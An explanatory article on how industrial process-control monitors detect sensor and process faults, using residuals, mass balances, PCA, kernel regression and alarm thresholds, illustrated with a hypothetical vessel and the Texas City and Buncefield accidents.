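# When automated monitors should hand anomalies to human operators in industrial process control

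## Sensors, automatic control and the operator's part

Industrial process control uses instruments, computers and powered valves to keep a plant, such as a refinery, chemical works or power station, at the temperatures, pressures, levels and flows its designers chose. Automatic controls do most of this work. A large plant may run several thousand of them at once, while a few operators in a control room watch screens and step in when something looks wrong. Many plants also run software that predicts an instrument's reading and compares it with the actual one. Someone has to decide in advance what happens when the two do not match, and whether an operator needs to know.

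### How a control loop uses a reading

The basic unit of automatic control is the loop. For example, a vessel may receive liquid through one pipe and release it through another, with a valve on the outlet. A level transmitter measures how full the vessel is and sends the result to a controller. The controller subtracts this number from the setpoint, the level the operators want, and moves the valve. In the most common design, the size of the move depends on the present difference, how differences have built up over time, and how fast the difference is changing. The level responds, the transmitter sends a new number, and the cycle repeats.

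The controller measures the liquid level only through the transmitter. If the transmitter starts to read low by 5% of its full range, the controller responds as if the level had dropped. It closes the outlet slightly, which holds liquid back until the reading returns to the setpoint. The true level is then 5% of range higher than intended, but the screen shows it on target, so evidence of the error has to come from outside the loop.

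### What sits above the loop

Engineers call the ordinary loops together the basic process control system. It should handle most abnormal situations unaided, according to Control Engineering's *Process Safety*. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, ordinary control keeps the plant within its normal operating limits, and protection systems keep it within separate safe operating limits, with a margin between the two.

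Alarms and operators work mostly in that margin. An alarm signals to the operator an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Under the international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), both the basic control system and the safety system above it can generate alarms. Where a plant relies on an alarm to reduce the risk of a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* includes in the alarm function the sensor, the device that sounds or displays the alarm, the operator's response, and the valve or other equipment through which the operator acts. The alarm can prevent an accident only if all of these are in place.

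The safety instrumented system is the next layer of protection above the operator. It uses sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control, to carry out trips. A trip is an automatic action that takes equipment to a safe state, such as shutting a vessel's inlet when the level gets too high. HSE does not normally class alarms as safety-related. They usually let operators correct a problem early, so the safety system has to act less often. Physical defences such as relief valves and bunds (walls that contain a spill) may back up the trips.

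If the high-level trip also relied on the low-reading transmitter described above, one fault would both overfill the vessel and keep the trip from acting. HSE therefore asks for protection sufficiently independent of the control system. Where the two share components, power supplies, cable routes or maintenance staff, it wants designers to consider how a common cause could affect both.

Anomaly-monitoring software uses readings that the control system already collects. It can send its output to a controller, a technician, an operator or the safety system, so it has no fixed place in this stack.

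### Readings, estimates and two kinds of fault

A reading is the value a physical sensor reports. An estimate is the value a model predicts from measurements of other quantities. The simplest estimate of the liquid in a vessel is the amount already there, plus what flowed in, minus what flowed out. When a plant uses an estimate as if it were a measurement, engineers call the model a soft sensor. IEEE's *Soft Sensors* dates the idea to the 1980s, and controllers now act on such estimates in real time.

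Soft sensors are built from physical laws or from past data. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for tracking equipment health, finds that models built on physics need an accurate description of the plant and usually assume steady running, so they lose accuracy while conditions are changing. Models fitted to data need large and varied records, and they need frequent updating as equipment ages and operating conditions shift. A learned monitor is software of this second type that estimates readings and flags departures from the estimates.

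The residual is the reading minus the estimate. If a transmitter shows 62 percent and the model predicts 60.5, the residual is +1.5 points. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the steps that lead to an alarm. The model produces an estimate, a comparison with the reading gives the residual, a scoring rule turns one or more residuals into a single score, and an alarm rule compares the score with a threshold.

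A monitor can fail at any of these steps, and an outdated model of normal operation is enough to make it unreliable. Shi and colleagues tested five detectors on recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant. They set each detector's threshold so that 99 percent of the normal training samples fell below it, which means about 1 percent of later normal samples should have exceeded it. For one detector, 1.3 percent did, but for the other four, between 78 and 80 percent did. The researchers could not tell from this measurement what had physically changed, but alarms from those four detectors would have been unusable at these thresholds.

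The same thing happens in working plants, though less dramatically. Wang and Chiang (2019), in *Monitoring Chemical Processes Using Judicious Fusion of Multi-Rate Sensor Data*, describe a soft sensor for product impurity at a pair of Dow Chemical Company distillation columns. They fitted it to data from four years earlier, then ran it without adjustment on two years of recent data. It exceeded its error limit after about 4,000 hours, or less than six months. Their adaptive version re-centred itself six times over the two years and followed the laboratory results much more closely.

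Building these models used to take an engineer who knew both the plant and the mathematics. In *PIA* (2026) an AI agent does much of that work. The agent is given the meaning of each signal, the connections between pumps, tanks and valves, the tank dimensions and the controllers' switching rules. From these it writes residuals that should stay nearly constant in normal operation. It tests each residual on normal data that was not used for fitting and counts the false alarms. It also shifts a signal by half a standard deviation and checks how much of this artificial error the residual detects. Each residual comes with a list of the components it involves, so an alarm includes a suggestion of where to look.

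Locating the fault is often the difficult part of responding to an anomaly. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its acceptable condition. That system may be the instrument or the process it measures. In a sensor fault, the instrument misreports a process that may be healthy, whereas in a process fault the process itself has changed and the instruments may be reporting it correctly. According to *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* (2026), the same sort of deviation can indicate either sensor drift, which is a sensor fault, or early material degradation, which is a process fault. The two kinds of fault call for different people. A technician recalibrates a drifting transmitter, but a blocked pipe needs an operator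 who can act on the process, possibly within minutes.

### An example vessel

A hypothetical vessel with illustrative numbers shows how these terms apply. It has two level transmitters, A and B, and its level controller acts on A. Each transmitter has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, in percent of full range, so about two thirds of its readings fall within half a point of the true level. Software also produces a learned estimate of the level, M, whose error has a standard deviation of 1 point. M is half as precise as either transmitter, but it is useful because the software computes it from flows and temperatures, without using A or B, so M does not drift when a transmitter does.

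Samples arrive every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. If the outlet blocks, the vessel overflows in 20 minutes, or 40 samples. This is the process safety time, the interval between a failure and the hazardous event it causes if nothing intervenes. Both transmitters may work perfectly throughout a blockage. If transmitter A drifts low instead, the process is fine at first, but the controller then overfills the vessel by the amount of the drift, so the sensor fault causes a process problem.

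### Five responses to an anomaly

When A and M begin to differ by more than usual, the monitor can keep the plant running on a substitute value, send a maintenance notice, raise an alarm, hand over control, or call for a trip. When the monitor should turn to a person depends on the response, because each one requires something different from that person. A trip requires no one to act until it is over.

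Carrying on with a substitute means that the controller uses B or M instead of A. In the example, switching to B does not reduce precision, but switching to M doubles the random error. Fink and colleagues describe soft sensors as backups that let a plant keep running when a physical sensor fails. Wang and Chiang's scheme does something similar for impurity. A laboratory result arrives every 12 hours, and an online analyser and the soft sensor each give a value every hour. When all three are available, the software discards any value that is too far from the others and takes a weighted average of the rest. Between laboratory results it has only two values, and if combining them would not improve precision, it keeps the one that has varied less over the past 48 hours. An instrument stuck at one value hardly varies at all, so this rule could select it. Nobody needs to act when the controller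 switches, but somebody should be told, because the plant then has one fewer instrument in reserve.

A maintenance notice reports that a device needs attention but requires no prompt action from the operator. For such discrepancies, HSE suggests a log instead of an alarm, as long as someone reviews the entries in time for maintenance staff to act. Instruments can also report on their own condition. *NE 107 has been revised*, from the automation users' association NAMUR, summarises the NE 107 recommendation, under which sensors and valves send standard status signals to operators, control systems or maintenance staff. Control Global's *Profound and Detailed* explains the four signals. "Failure" means that the output is invalid, and "check function" that it is temporarily invalid because of a test or calibration. "Out of specification" means that the device is working outside its set range,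 and "maintenance required" that the output is still valid but the device is about to lose some of its capability. Software can attach these signals to the reading. In the OPC Foundation's *Condensed Status restricted to NE 107*, a specification for exchanging plant data, a value from a failed device is flagged "bad" and one from an out-of-specification device "uncertain".

*When is an alarm not an alarm*, by the safety engineering consultancy exida, applies the standard definition strictly, so messages meant for a technician and messages whose consequences are not imminent do not count as alarms. The standards put many such messages in a residual category called alerts, and in 2023 the International Society of Automation (ISA) issued separate guidance on notifications for maintenance staff, engineers and managers. On this reading, a slow drift in A calls for a notice if B is healthy and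 in control, while a rising level behind a blocked outlet calls for an alarm because the operator has less than 20 minutes to act, for example by cutting the inflow.

When the monitor only raises an alarm, the controller normally keeps running while the operator investigates. In a handover of control, automation stops acting on some part of the plant and a person takes over the decisions. For example, if the monitor can no longer determine which of A, B and M is reliable, the controller might freeze the outlet valve and leave the operator to set it by hand. The operator then has to run the loop as well as find the fault, and may have been busy with another unit a minute earlier.

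A trip acts without waiting for an operator. This helps when time is short, because people need minutes to respond and sometimes respond wrongly, but a trip also stops production. A learned monitor that could call for a trip would link ordinary control to the safety instrumented system, so HSE's demand for independence would apply to that link. The vessel's own high-level trip would still have to work with the monitor switched off.

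### Two opposite errors

A monitor with any of these responses can alert an operator unnecessarily or fail to alert one who is needed. Wang and Chiang describe both errors in terms of product quality. The company and its customer lose money if the plant misses an off-specification batch, and the plant pays for unnecessary corrections if it reacts to a false alarm about good product.

In the example vessel, a needless call might begin when the feedstock changes to one the model doesn't account for. M moves away from the true level, the residual grows, and an operator leaves other work to check two transmitters that are both working properly. After enough of these calls, the operator may doubt the next one. A missed call might begin when A drifts low by an amount within the normal error of M, while the controller keeps filling the vessel. Raising the threshold on the residual reduces needless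 calls but increases missed faults.

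## What a disagreement between sensors can and cannot show

Calculating a residual requires an estimate, and every estimate depends on an assumption about how measurements are related. For instance, two transmitters on one vessel should agree, and liquid that enters a tank and does not leave should raise its level. A large residual shows that such an assumption no longer holds, but not whether the cause is in an instrument, the process or the model. How far an engineer can narrow down the cause depends on how the software calculated the estimate and what else the plant measures.

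### Averages and votes

When several sensors measure the same quantity, the simplest estimate is their average or median. Suppose in the example vessel transmitter A reads 62, transmitter B reads 55 and the learned estimate M is 56 (percent of range, and illustrative as before). A's error raises the average to 57.7, while the median is 56 and would still be 56 if A read 90.

A weighted average can also limit the leak. The Electric Power Research Institute developed one for nuclear plants in the early 1990s, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2008) describes it. For each sensor, the software counts how many of the others agree with it to within a set tolerance and uses that count as the sensor's weight. If each transmitter may be off by 1 point and M by 2, A agrees with neither of the others and gets a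 weight of 0. B and M agree with each other, so each gets a weight of 1, and the estimate is their average, 55.5. If no two sensors agree, the method gives no estimate.

Two nuclear stations, Catawba and V.C. Summer, used this program for troubleshooting with good results. But it did poorly where few sensors measured the same quantity, and it could not detect a whole group drifting in the same direction at the same rate. Both stations, like most others, later moved to models that relate different quantities to each other.

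### Mass and energy balances

The most transparent relation between different quantities is the mass balance. For a tank of liquid with constant density, over one sampling interval:

residual = V(now) − V(before) − (inflow − outflow) × interval

V is the volume that the level reading implies. If the meters are accurate and there is no leak, the residual stays close to zero. An energy balance applies the same check to heat. In a heat exchanger, the cold stream should gain the heat that the hot stream loses, apart from losses to the surroundings.

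Data reconciliation compares readings across a network of pipes and tanks. The software adjusts all the readings together, changing them as little as possible to make every material balance hold, and it moves the less precise readings more. If one meter shows 100 cubic metres an hour entering a pipe and an equally precise one shows 97 leaving it, both become 98.5. This works for small random errors. When one meter is badly wrong, the adjustment spreads its error to the accurate ones, so the software has to find and remove gross errors first.

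*Detection and Diagnosis of Data Reconciliation Problems*, by Han, Shah and colleagues, describes a balance on a caustic tank at a Canadian pulp and paper company. The tank held about 200 cubic metres and fed six pipes, each with a flow meter. Trucks refilled it occasionally, and no meter recorded the deliveries, so the balance worked only between them, when the inflow had to be zero. Over 40,000 one-minute samples, the average residual was negative. The company's process engineer confirmed that nothing was leaking.

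The researchers then assumed that the level sensor was accurate and calculated the scale error in each flow meter that would best close the balance. Five of the meters had factors between 1.01 and 1.05, and the sixth had a factor of 1.74. A scale error in the level sensor would have changed all six factors by the same proportion, so the single outlier was fairly good evidence that this meter was at fault. Someone had reset it to a range of 0 to 15 litres a minute while the control system still converted its signal as if the range were 0 to 25, an error of a factor of 1.67.

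This method would not have detected a constant offset in the level sensor, because the balance uses only the change in level from one sample to the next, and an offset cancels out of that change.

### Estimates fitted to past data

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for relations like these in the plant's records instead of deriving them from physics. It first rescales every sensor to a mean of zero and the same spread. It then finds the few directions in which the readings vary together, and treats anything outside those directions as error. Write z for the list of rescaled readings and P for the matrix whose columns are the chosen directions. The estimates are

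ẑ = P Pᵀ z = C z

Multiplying by Pᵀ compresses the readings into a few scores, and multiplying by P expands the scores back into an estimate of each signal. If A, B and M normally rise and fall together by equal amounts, one direction is enough to describe them. Every entry of C is then one third, so the estimate of each signal is the average of all three readings, 57.7.

The estimate of A therefore depends partly on A, which is awkward if A is the faulty one. Lieftucht, Kruger and Irwin, in *Improved Diagnosis of Sensor Faults Using Multivariate Statistics*, give the formula for rebuilding sensor i from the others alone, where cᵢⱼ is the entry of C in row i and column j:

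rebuilt zᵢ = Σ cᵢⱼ zⱼ / (1 − cᵢᵢ), summing over every j except i

When every entry equals one third, the rebuilt value of A is the average of B and M, or 55.5, and A's residual grows from 4.3 to 6.5.

Kernel methods fit no equation. They keep a library of past normal states, each of them a full set of readings from one moment, and average the states that most resemble the present. For stored states X₁, X₂ and so on,

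estimate = Σ wₖ Xₖ / Σ wₖ, with wₖ = exp(−dₖ² / 2h²)

Here dₖ is the distance between the current readings and state k (the square root of the summed squared differences). The bandwidth h sets how quickly a state's influence falls as that distance grows. If h is too small, the estimate jumps from one stored state to the next, and if it is too large, the estimate approaches the average of all stored states. Engineers call this method auto-associative kernel regression. It is "auto-associative" because the model estimates the same signals it receives.

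For example, suppose a library holds only three states, in which A, B and M all stood at 50, all at 55 or all at 60. With a bandwidth of 3 and present readings of 62, 55 and 56, the state at 60 gets a weight of 0.082, the state at 55 gets 0.062, and the state at 50 gets almost nothing. The estimate for all three signals is 57.8. A real library may hold 500 states, but the arithmetic is the same.

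Argonne National Laboratory developed a close relative, the multivariate state estimation technique (MSET), for nuclear plants. It also compares the plant's current state with stored states, but it corrects the weights for how much the stored states resemble each other. It typically needs only about 50 stored states. The correction involves inverting a matrix, and the result becomes unstable if some of the states are nearly alike. The review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that MSET is kernel regression with a more complicated weighting that has no apparent advantage for monitoring sensors. In practice, software using MSET at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona has detected both a sensor fault (a failed temperature sensor) and a process fault (a failing seal on a reactor coolant pump).

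An auto-associative neural network learns to reproduce its inputs after passing them through a narrow middle layer. If one underlying relation governs four sensors, a single unit in that layer may be enough. The network must then reconstruct four readings from one number, so noise or faults that do not fit the relation tend to be missing from the output. The method is much like PCA, but with curved relations in place of straight ones. Training for too long makes the network fit the noise, so engineers stop when its error on separate data begins to rise. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered such networks too unpredictable for key safety functions, including sensor calibration checks.

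### How one bad reading spoils the other estimates

In the worked example, transmitter B is healthy and reads 55, but PCA estimates it at 57.7 and kernel regression at 57.8. B therefore has a residual of almost −3 points, more than five times its random error. M's residual is almost −2. Both residuals arise entirely because A's false reading has raised the estimates for B and M. Engineers call this spillover, or cross-sensitivity. A monitor that checked each sensor only by its own residual could report three faults when only A is faulty.

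The same leak makes the real fault look smaller. If S is the share of a sensor's error that passes into its own estimate, then

residual = (1 − S) × error

In the PCA example S is one third, so an error of 6.5 points produced a residual of only 4.3. With S at 0.2, a sensor has to drift by 1.25 percent before its residual reaches 1 percent. With S at 1, the estimate fully follows the faulty reading, so the residual stays at zero and the fault is invisible. Such a model can look excellent on healthy data because its estimates always match the readings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviewers therefore test a model by adding an artificial drift to each input, one at a time, and recording how every estimate changes.

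A fault in A or B cannot affect M, but a fault in one of the flow meters or temperature sensors that M depends on would corrupt M without affecting A or B.

### Conditions the model has not met

Models fitted to data also go wrong when the plant moves beyond the conditions in the training data. A kernel estimate is an average of stored states, so it cannot fall outside their range. If operators deliberately fill the vessel to 75 and the stored states stop at 60, the estimate is 60 for all three signals, and all three show a residual of 15 points although nothing is wrong. PCA extrapolates in a straight line, which is sometimes right. A neural network's estimates outside the training range are hard to predict.

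Ordinary changes in operating conditions can take a plant outside the data its monitoring model was trained on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review gives the example of unusually cold cooling water in a condenser, and notes that training data do not always include start-ups and shutdowns. It recommends a separate check on whether the plant's present state resembles the training data, and advises against using a nonlinear model when it does not. Another option is a hybrid model that falls back on physical laws in unfamiliar conditions, but this requires an accurate physical model.

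Refitting the model to newer data is the obvious remedy, but if a sensor has been drifting, the refitted model will treat the drift as normal operation. The review therefore advises refitting only after someone has investigated and knows why it is necessary.

### Finding the culprit

With three signals, comparing them in pairs avoids spillover. The random error of the difference between two signals is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, which is 0.71 points for A and B, and 1.12 points for M paired with either transmitter.

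| Difference | Value | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | 7 | 9.9 |
| A − M | 6 | 5.4 |
| B − M | −1 | 0.9 |

Both large differences involve A, and the one that leaves A out is ordinary. Assuming a single fault, it is in A.

Milek and Kraus, in *Use of Analytic Redundancy in Fault-Tolerant Sensor Systems*, generalise this to any number of sensors. For each sensor, they build one residual that the sensor does not influence. A fault in sensor 5 then disturbs every residual except the one that omits sensor 5. In a simulation with ten variables, they added an offset to one variable. The offset was too small for a fixed limit on the reading to catch reliably, but the pattern of residuals identified the right variable.

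The size and shape of the error can also suggest what is wrong with the instrument. A steady non-zero error indicates an offset, and an error that grows with the estimate indicates a wrong scale. If the error changes by the same amount as the estimate but in the opposite direction, the instrument is stuck, because its reading stays constant while the estimate changes.

The pattern of failed physical relations can also help locate a fault. At the caustic tank, Han and colleagues checked seven relations: the mass balance and, for each of the six outlet valves, the flow expected at a given opening. A faulty flow meter upsets the mass balance and the relation for its own valve, while a faulty valve-position sensor upsets only the valve relation. On 29 May 2003, their monitor raised an alarm in which the mass balance and the relation for valve 5 had failed and the other five held. They suspected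 flow meter 5, and the company's engineer confirmed that it was faulty. However, a faulty level sensor and a leaking tank both upset only the mass balance, and the researchers say their scheme cannot tell them apart.

An alternative is to replace each sensor's readings in turn with estimates from the other sensors and see which replacement makes the alarm go away. Lieftucht and colleagues found that replacing one sensor's readings changes the statistics of the whole set, so the old alarm limits no longer apply. In their simulation of ten sensors, fault-free readings looked abnormal after the software replaced one sensor's values, but recalculating the statistics made them look normal again. An engineer who skipped that step could wrongly rule out the faulty sensor.

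The larger difficulty is that these methods rely on assumptions about where faults occur. Milek and Kraus explicitly assume that the process has no faults. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that every sensor works and that abnormal readings are symptoms of a process fault. In its example, a leak in a water network disturbs the readings of several healthy sensors, so the largest residual does not necessarily identify the cause. The software learns from normal data which signals influence which others, then looks for the smallest sets of altered influences that would explain the symptoms. In the paper's experiments, it identified the faulty components.

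When sensors disagree, a monitor can assume the process is normal and attribute the disagreement to a faulty instrument, or assume the instruments are accurate and attribute it to the process. Either approach is reasonable when its assumption holds. When it doesn't, the first will report a leak as an instrument fault, the second will report a drifting instrument as a process fault, and nothing in the output will look wrong.

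### When both transmitters disagree with the model

Now suppose A and B both read 62 while M is 55. Each differs from M by 7 points, or 6.3 standard deviations, so comparing the pairs suggests that M is at fault. A vote also favors A and B because they agree, so M gets no weight and the estimate is 62.

M may be wrong. The feedstock may have changed to one the model does not fit, or a flow meter that supplies M may have failed. But the same numbers could also come from a common-mode fault, which affects both transmitters in the same way. If both infer the level from the pressure of the liquid above them, a liquid 13 percent denser than their calibration assumes makes both read 62 when the true level is 55.

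A process fault could also explain the disagreement. Suppose a leaking valve lets in liquid that no meter records. The controller holds the level at 62 by releasing more liquid, so metered outflow exceeds metered inflow and M slowly falls to 55, as if the vessel were emptying. Both transmitters and M's inputs are then correct, and the discrepancy is evidence of a real problem in the plant.

All of these explanations predict the same values for A, B and M, so distinguishing them requires a different kind of evidence, not further calculation on those values. A third transmitter of the same kind would not help, because it would read 62 in every case.

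| Explanation | Level measured by hand | A and B with inlet and outlet closed for a few minutes | Flow meters against a portable meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both transmitters read high | 55 | steady | agree |
| Unmetered liquid is entering | 62 | rising | agree |
| The model no longer fits the feedstock | 62 | steady | agree |
| A flow meter that supplies M is wrong | 62 | steady | disagree |

If the transmitters' readings start to differ from the model's estimate when a new feedstock arrives, the timing suggests that the model is outdated. But the new feedstock may also be denser, which would make both transmitters read wrongly from the same day, so the timing alone is weak evidence. A dipstick measurement does not depend on density, so it shows whether the transmitters are wrong.

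These checks take time, and the example vessel can overflow in 20 minutes. Until someone has finished them, it is prudent to treat the higher reading as the true level if the danger is an overflow, and the lower one if the danger is a pump running dry. The worst case is the reverse of this example, with A and B at 55 and M at 62, because a vote would discard the only sign that the vessel is too full.

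The main argument for having an estimate that does not come from duplicate sensors is that it can reveal a drift that the duplicates share. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, models that relate different quantities can detect such a drift while the plant is running, but comparisons among duplicates miss it, so it goes undetected until a manual calibration.

### Texas City, March 2005

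On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a 52-metre distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people. The tower's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the transmitter's readings with the levels that investigators later calculated.

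| Time | Transmitter reading | Height the reading implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

A mass balance would have exposed this within minutes. At 10:10 the feed was 20,000 barrels a day, or about 132 cubic metres an hour. In a tower 3.8 metres across, that raises the level by 11.6 metres an hour if nothing leaves. The tower held about 4 metres of liquid when the feed restarted at 9:51, so the same arithmetic gives about 20 metres at 11:16, which matches the CSB's figure.

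The outflow meter was wrong as well. It showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving through a valve that was shut. Even if that false outflow is subtracted from the inflow, the level should have risen by about 9 metres an hour, enough to fill the transmitter's whole span in ten minutes, but the level reading fell. Although the imbalance was detectable despite the two faulty instruments, somebody had to calculate it, and the CSB found that the control display did not give operators adequate information about the difference between flow in and flow out.

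The residual would not have shown whether the transmitter was faulty, because liquid escaping by an unmetered route would have produced the same mismatch, as at the caustic tank. In either case, the safe response was to stop the feed, because more than 100 cubic metres of flammable liquid an hour was unaccounted for.

Two instruments had disagreed earlier, in a simpler way. During the night, operators filled the tower until the transmitter read 99 percent. A separate high-level switch should have sounded at about 78 percent but stayed silent. One of the two instruments had to be wrong, but nobody noticed the silence. By 13:04 the transmitter's reading had drifted down to 78 percent, so the switch no longer clearly contradicted it. A sight glass on the tower could have settled the question, but residue had made it unreadable for several years.

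The people on shift also had ordinary explanations for what they saw. The board operator believed the level normally dropped as the tower heated up. When the pressure rose, the crew attributed it to overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in previous start-ups.

A learned monitor might have had the same weakness. The CSB found that most start-ups of this unit had involved high liquid levels in the tower. A model trained on those start-ups would have classified overfilling as normal, and one trained only on steady operation would have been outside its training data all morning.

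### Buncefield, December 2005

On the night of 10 December 2005, the level gauge on Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, stuck while the tank was filling with petrol from a pipeline. The tank could hold 6 million litres. According to *Buncefield*, an account by Britain's major-hazard regulators (the Competent Authority), the gauge display went flat at 03:05 while the tank continued to fill. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people.

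The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's initial report of 2006 gives slightly different times, with the gauge static from about 03:00 and the tank full at about 05:20. It puts the flow at about 550 cubic metres an hour, or 9.2 percent of the tank's capacity each hour. If nothing was leaving the tank, a mass balance would have developed as follows.

| Time since the gauge stuck | Petrol added | Reading minus estimate |
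|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92 m³ | −1.5% of capacity |
| 30 minutes | 275 m³ | −4.6% |
| 1 hour | 550 m³ | −9.2% |
| 2 hours 20 minutes (tank full) | 1,283 m³ | −21.4% |

The mismatch each minute is only 0.15 percent of capacity, which could pass for noise. But it has the same sign every minute, so the running total becomes unmistakable. Even if errors in the gauge and the flow figure made the balance uncertain by 3 percent of capacity, a generous allowance, the total would have exceeded that after 20 minutes, about two hours before the tank was full.

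The same arithmetic casts doubt on the claim in ARIA, the French government's accident database, that the gauge stuck at two thirds of capacity. Filling the remaining 2,000 cubic metres at the reported flow would have taken more than three and a half hours, but the tank overflowed well before then. Calculating back from the overflow gives a frozen reading of 77 to 79 percent.

Comparing the level instruments would not have helped. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used the stuck reading, so they could not sound. An independent switch higher up should have stopped the delivery, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. A high-level switch gives no signal until the liquid reaches it, so a failed switch looks the same as a working one while the tank is filling normally. The flow was the only evidence independent of both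 the gauge and the switch.

Even a large residual would not have shown whether the gauge had stuck or the petrol was going into another tank. The second explanation was plausible because the Competent Authority found evidence that supervisors were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. The levels in the other tanks and the gauge's history would have helped to decide. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or possibly 19 according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The supervisors could also have quickly tested the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, as they sometimes did to free it. This would have given them a fresh reading.

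That history could also have misled a monitor trained on it. Without careful cleaning, the autumn's records would have included about one frozen gauge a week labelled as normal operation.

The supervisors had no access to the pipeline's monitoring system, so they had no independent information on whether the pipeline was delivering, or how fast, to compare with the level reading. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to about 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded.

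## Telling a real disagreement from noise

At Buncefield, the mismatch in any single minute was indistinguishable from noise, but the running total soon stood out. A monitor can judge each sample separately or accumulate evidence over many samples. Either way, someone has to set a threshold, usually starting from how the plant behaves when nothing is wrong. A residual that crosses such a threshold is unusual but not necessarily dangerous.

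### A limit on one residual

In the example vessel, the residual A − M has a standard deviation of 1.12 points. A common rule flags any sample more than three standard deviations from zero, here 3.35 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 0.27 percent of healthy samples fall outside that limit. At 2,880 samples a day, a healthy vessel produces about 8 false alarms a day.

The rule finds large faults faster than small ones. Suppose A starts to read low by 1.12 points, or one standard deviation. Each sample then has a 2.3 percent chance of crossing the limit, so the first crossing takes 44 samples on average, or 22 minutes. If A reads low by three standard deviations, half the samples cross the limit, and the average delay is one minute.

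Moving the limit out to four standard deviations cuts false alarms to one every five or six days. But the monitor then takes about six hours to detect the small shift, because noise large enough to push a shifted reading past the limit is much rarer.

False alarms also add up across a plant. If a monitor applies the three-standard-deviation rule to 50 independent residuals, at least one of them crosses its limit in 12.6 percent of healthy samples, or more than 360 times a day.

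### One limit for many signals

Principal component analysis offers a way to combine the residuals. It splits a set of readings into a part that follows the usual relations between sensors and a part that does not, and the monitor puts a limit on each. The squared prediction error, or SPE, covers the part that does not fit:

SPE = Σ (readingᵢ − estimateᵢ)²

Hotelling's T-squared covers the part that fits. It measures how far the plant has moved along its usual directions of variation:

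T² = Σ tₖ² / λₖ

Here tₖ is the plant's score on direction k, measured from the normal average, and λₖ is the variance of that score in normal operation.

The earlier example, with A at 62, B at 55 and M at 56, gave an estimate of 57.7 for all three signals. The SPE is 4.3² + 2.7² + 1.7², or about 29. In a healthy vessel it averages 1 and exceeds about 5 in 1 percent of samples, so 29 is far outside the limit. A high SPE like this means that a relation between signals has broken. If the average of the three signals normally stays around 55 with a standard deviation of 2 (again illustrative), T² is 1.8, well under its 1 percent limit of 6.6. If operators instead fill the vessel to 75 and all three signals agree, the SPE is close to zero but T² is 100. A high T² with a low SPE means that the plant is in an unusual state but its signals still agree.

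*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) dates this procedure to the early 1990s and notes that its founders described the main difficulty. If the reference data cover too narrow a range of operation, the monitor alarms too often, and if they cover too wide a range, it loses sensitivity. The textbook formulas for both limits assume normally distributed errors, one steady operating point and independent samples.

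### Limits taken from past scores

A neural network's scores seldom follow a distribution with a known formula, so engineers run the detector on normal data held out of training and set the threshold at a chosen quantile of the scores. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile should flag one normal sample in a thousand, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Ozgunay and colleagues set such a threshold separately for each sensor, choosing the quantile so that the share of flagged samples in normal validation data matches a target. They use separate thresholds because many detectors combine the sensors' scores into one by taking the largest, which tends to hide a gradual fault in one sensor behind sudden movements in others.

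Estimating extreme quantiles takes a lot of data. One day of normal operation in the example vessel contains only about three samples above the 99.9th percentile, compared with about 20 in a week, so a threshold based on one day is little better than a guess.

A quantile limit also relies on the assumption that future normal operation will resemble the data used to set it. That assumption failed badly for four of the five detectors at the water-treatment test plant.

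Conformal prediction is a more formal version of the quantile method. It converts each new score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of stored normal scores that are at least as high. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) proposes plotting this p-value on a chart for operators, because traditional control charts rest on statistical assumptions that plants often violate. Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't depend on a bell curve, but the basic version still needs new normal samples to be interchangeable with the stored ones.

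Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) relax that requirement. Their method continually reweights past prediction errors so the score can still serve as a false-alarm rate after conditions shift. In a plant, this carries the same risk as refitting the model, because the threshold may adapt to a drifting transmitter.

### Timers and deadbands

Most control systems already include simple tools for suppressing alarms caused by noise. One is the on-delay timer, which raises an alarm only if the signal stays beyond its limit for a set time. If the example monitor requires two consecutive samples beyond three standard deviations, independent noise causes one false alarm in 48 days instead of 8 a day. However, the monitor also takes longer to detect faults, especially small ones. The average detection time rises from 22 minutes to more than 16 hours for a one-standard-deviation shift, and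 from one minute to three for a three-standard-deviation shift. Some timers use a less strict rule, such as three of the last five samples, so that one sample within the limit does not restart the count.

Deadbands reduce chattering, in which an alarm repeatedly clears and returns because the signal is close to its limit. With a deadband, the alarm starts at one value and clears only at a safer one. If the average residual is exactly at the limit and the noise is independent, a monitor without a deadband raises about 30 new alarms an hour. A deadband of one standard deviation reduces that to 14, and one of two standard deviations to fewer than 3. The deadband does not prevent or delay the first alarm.

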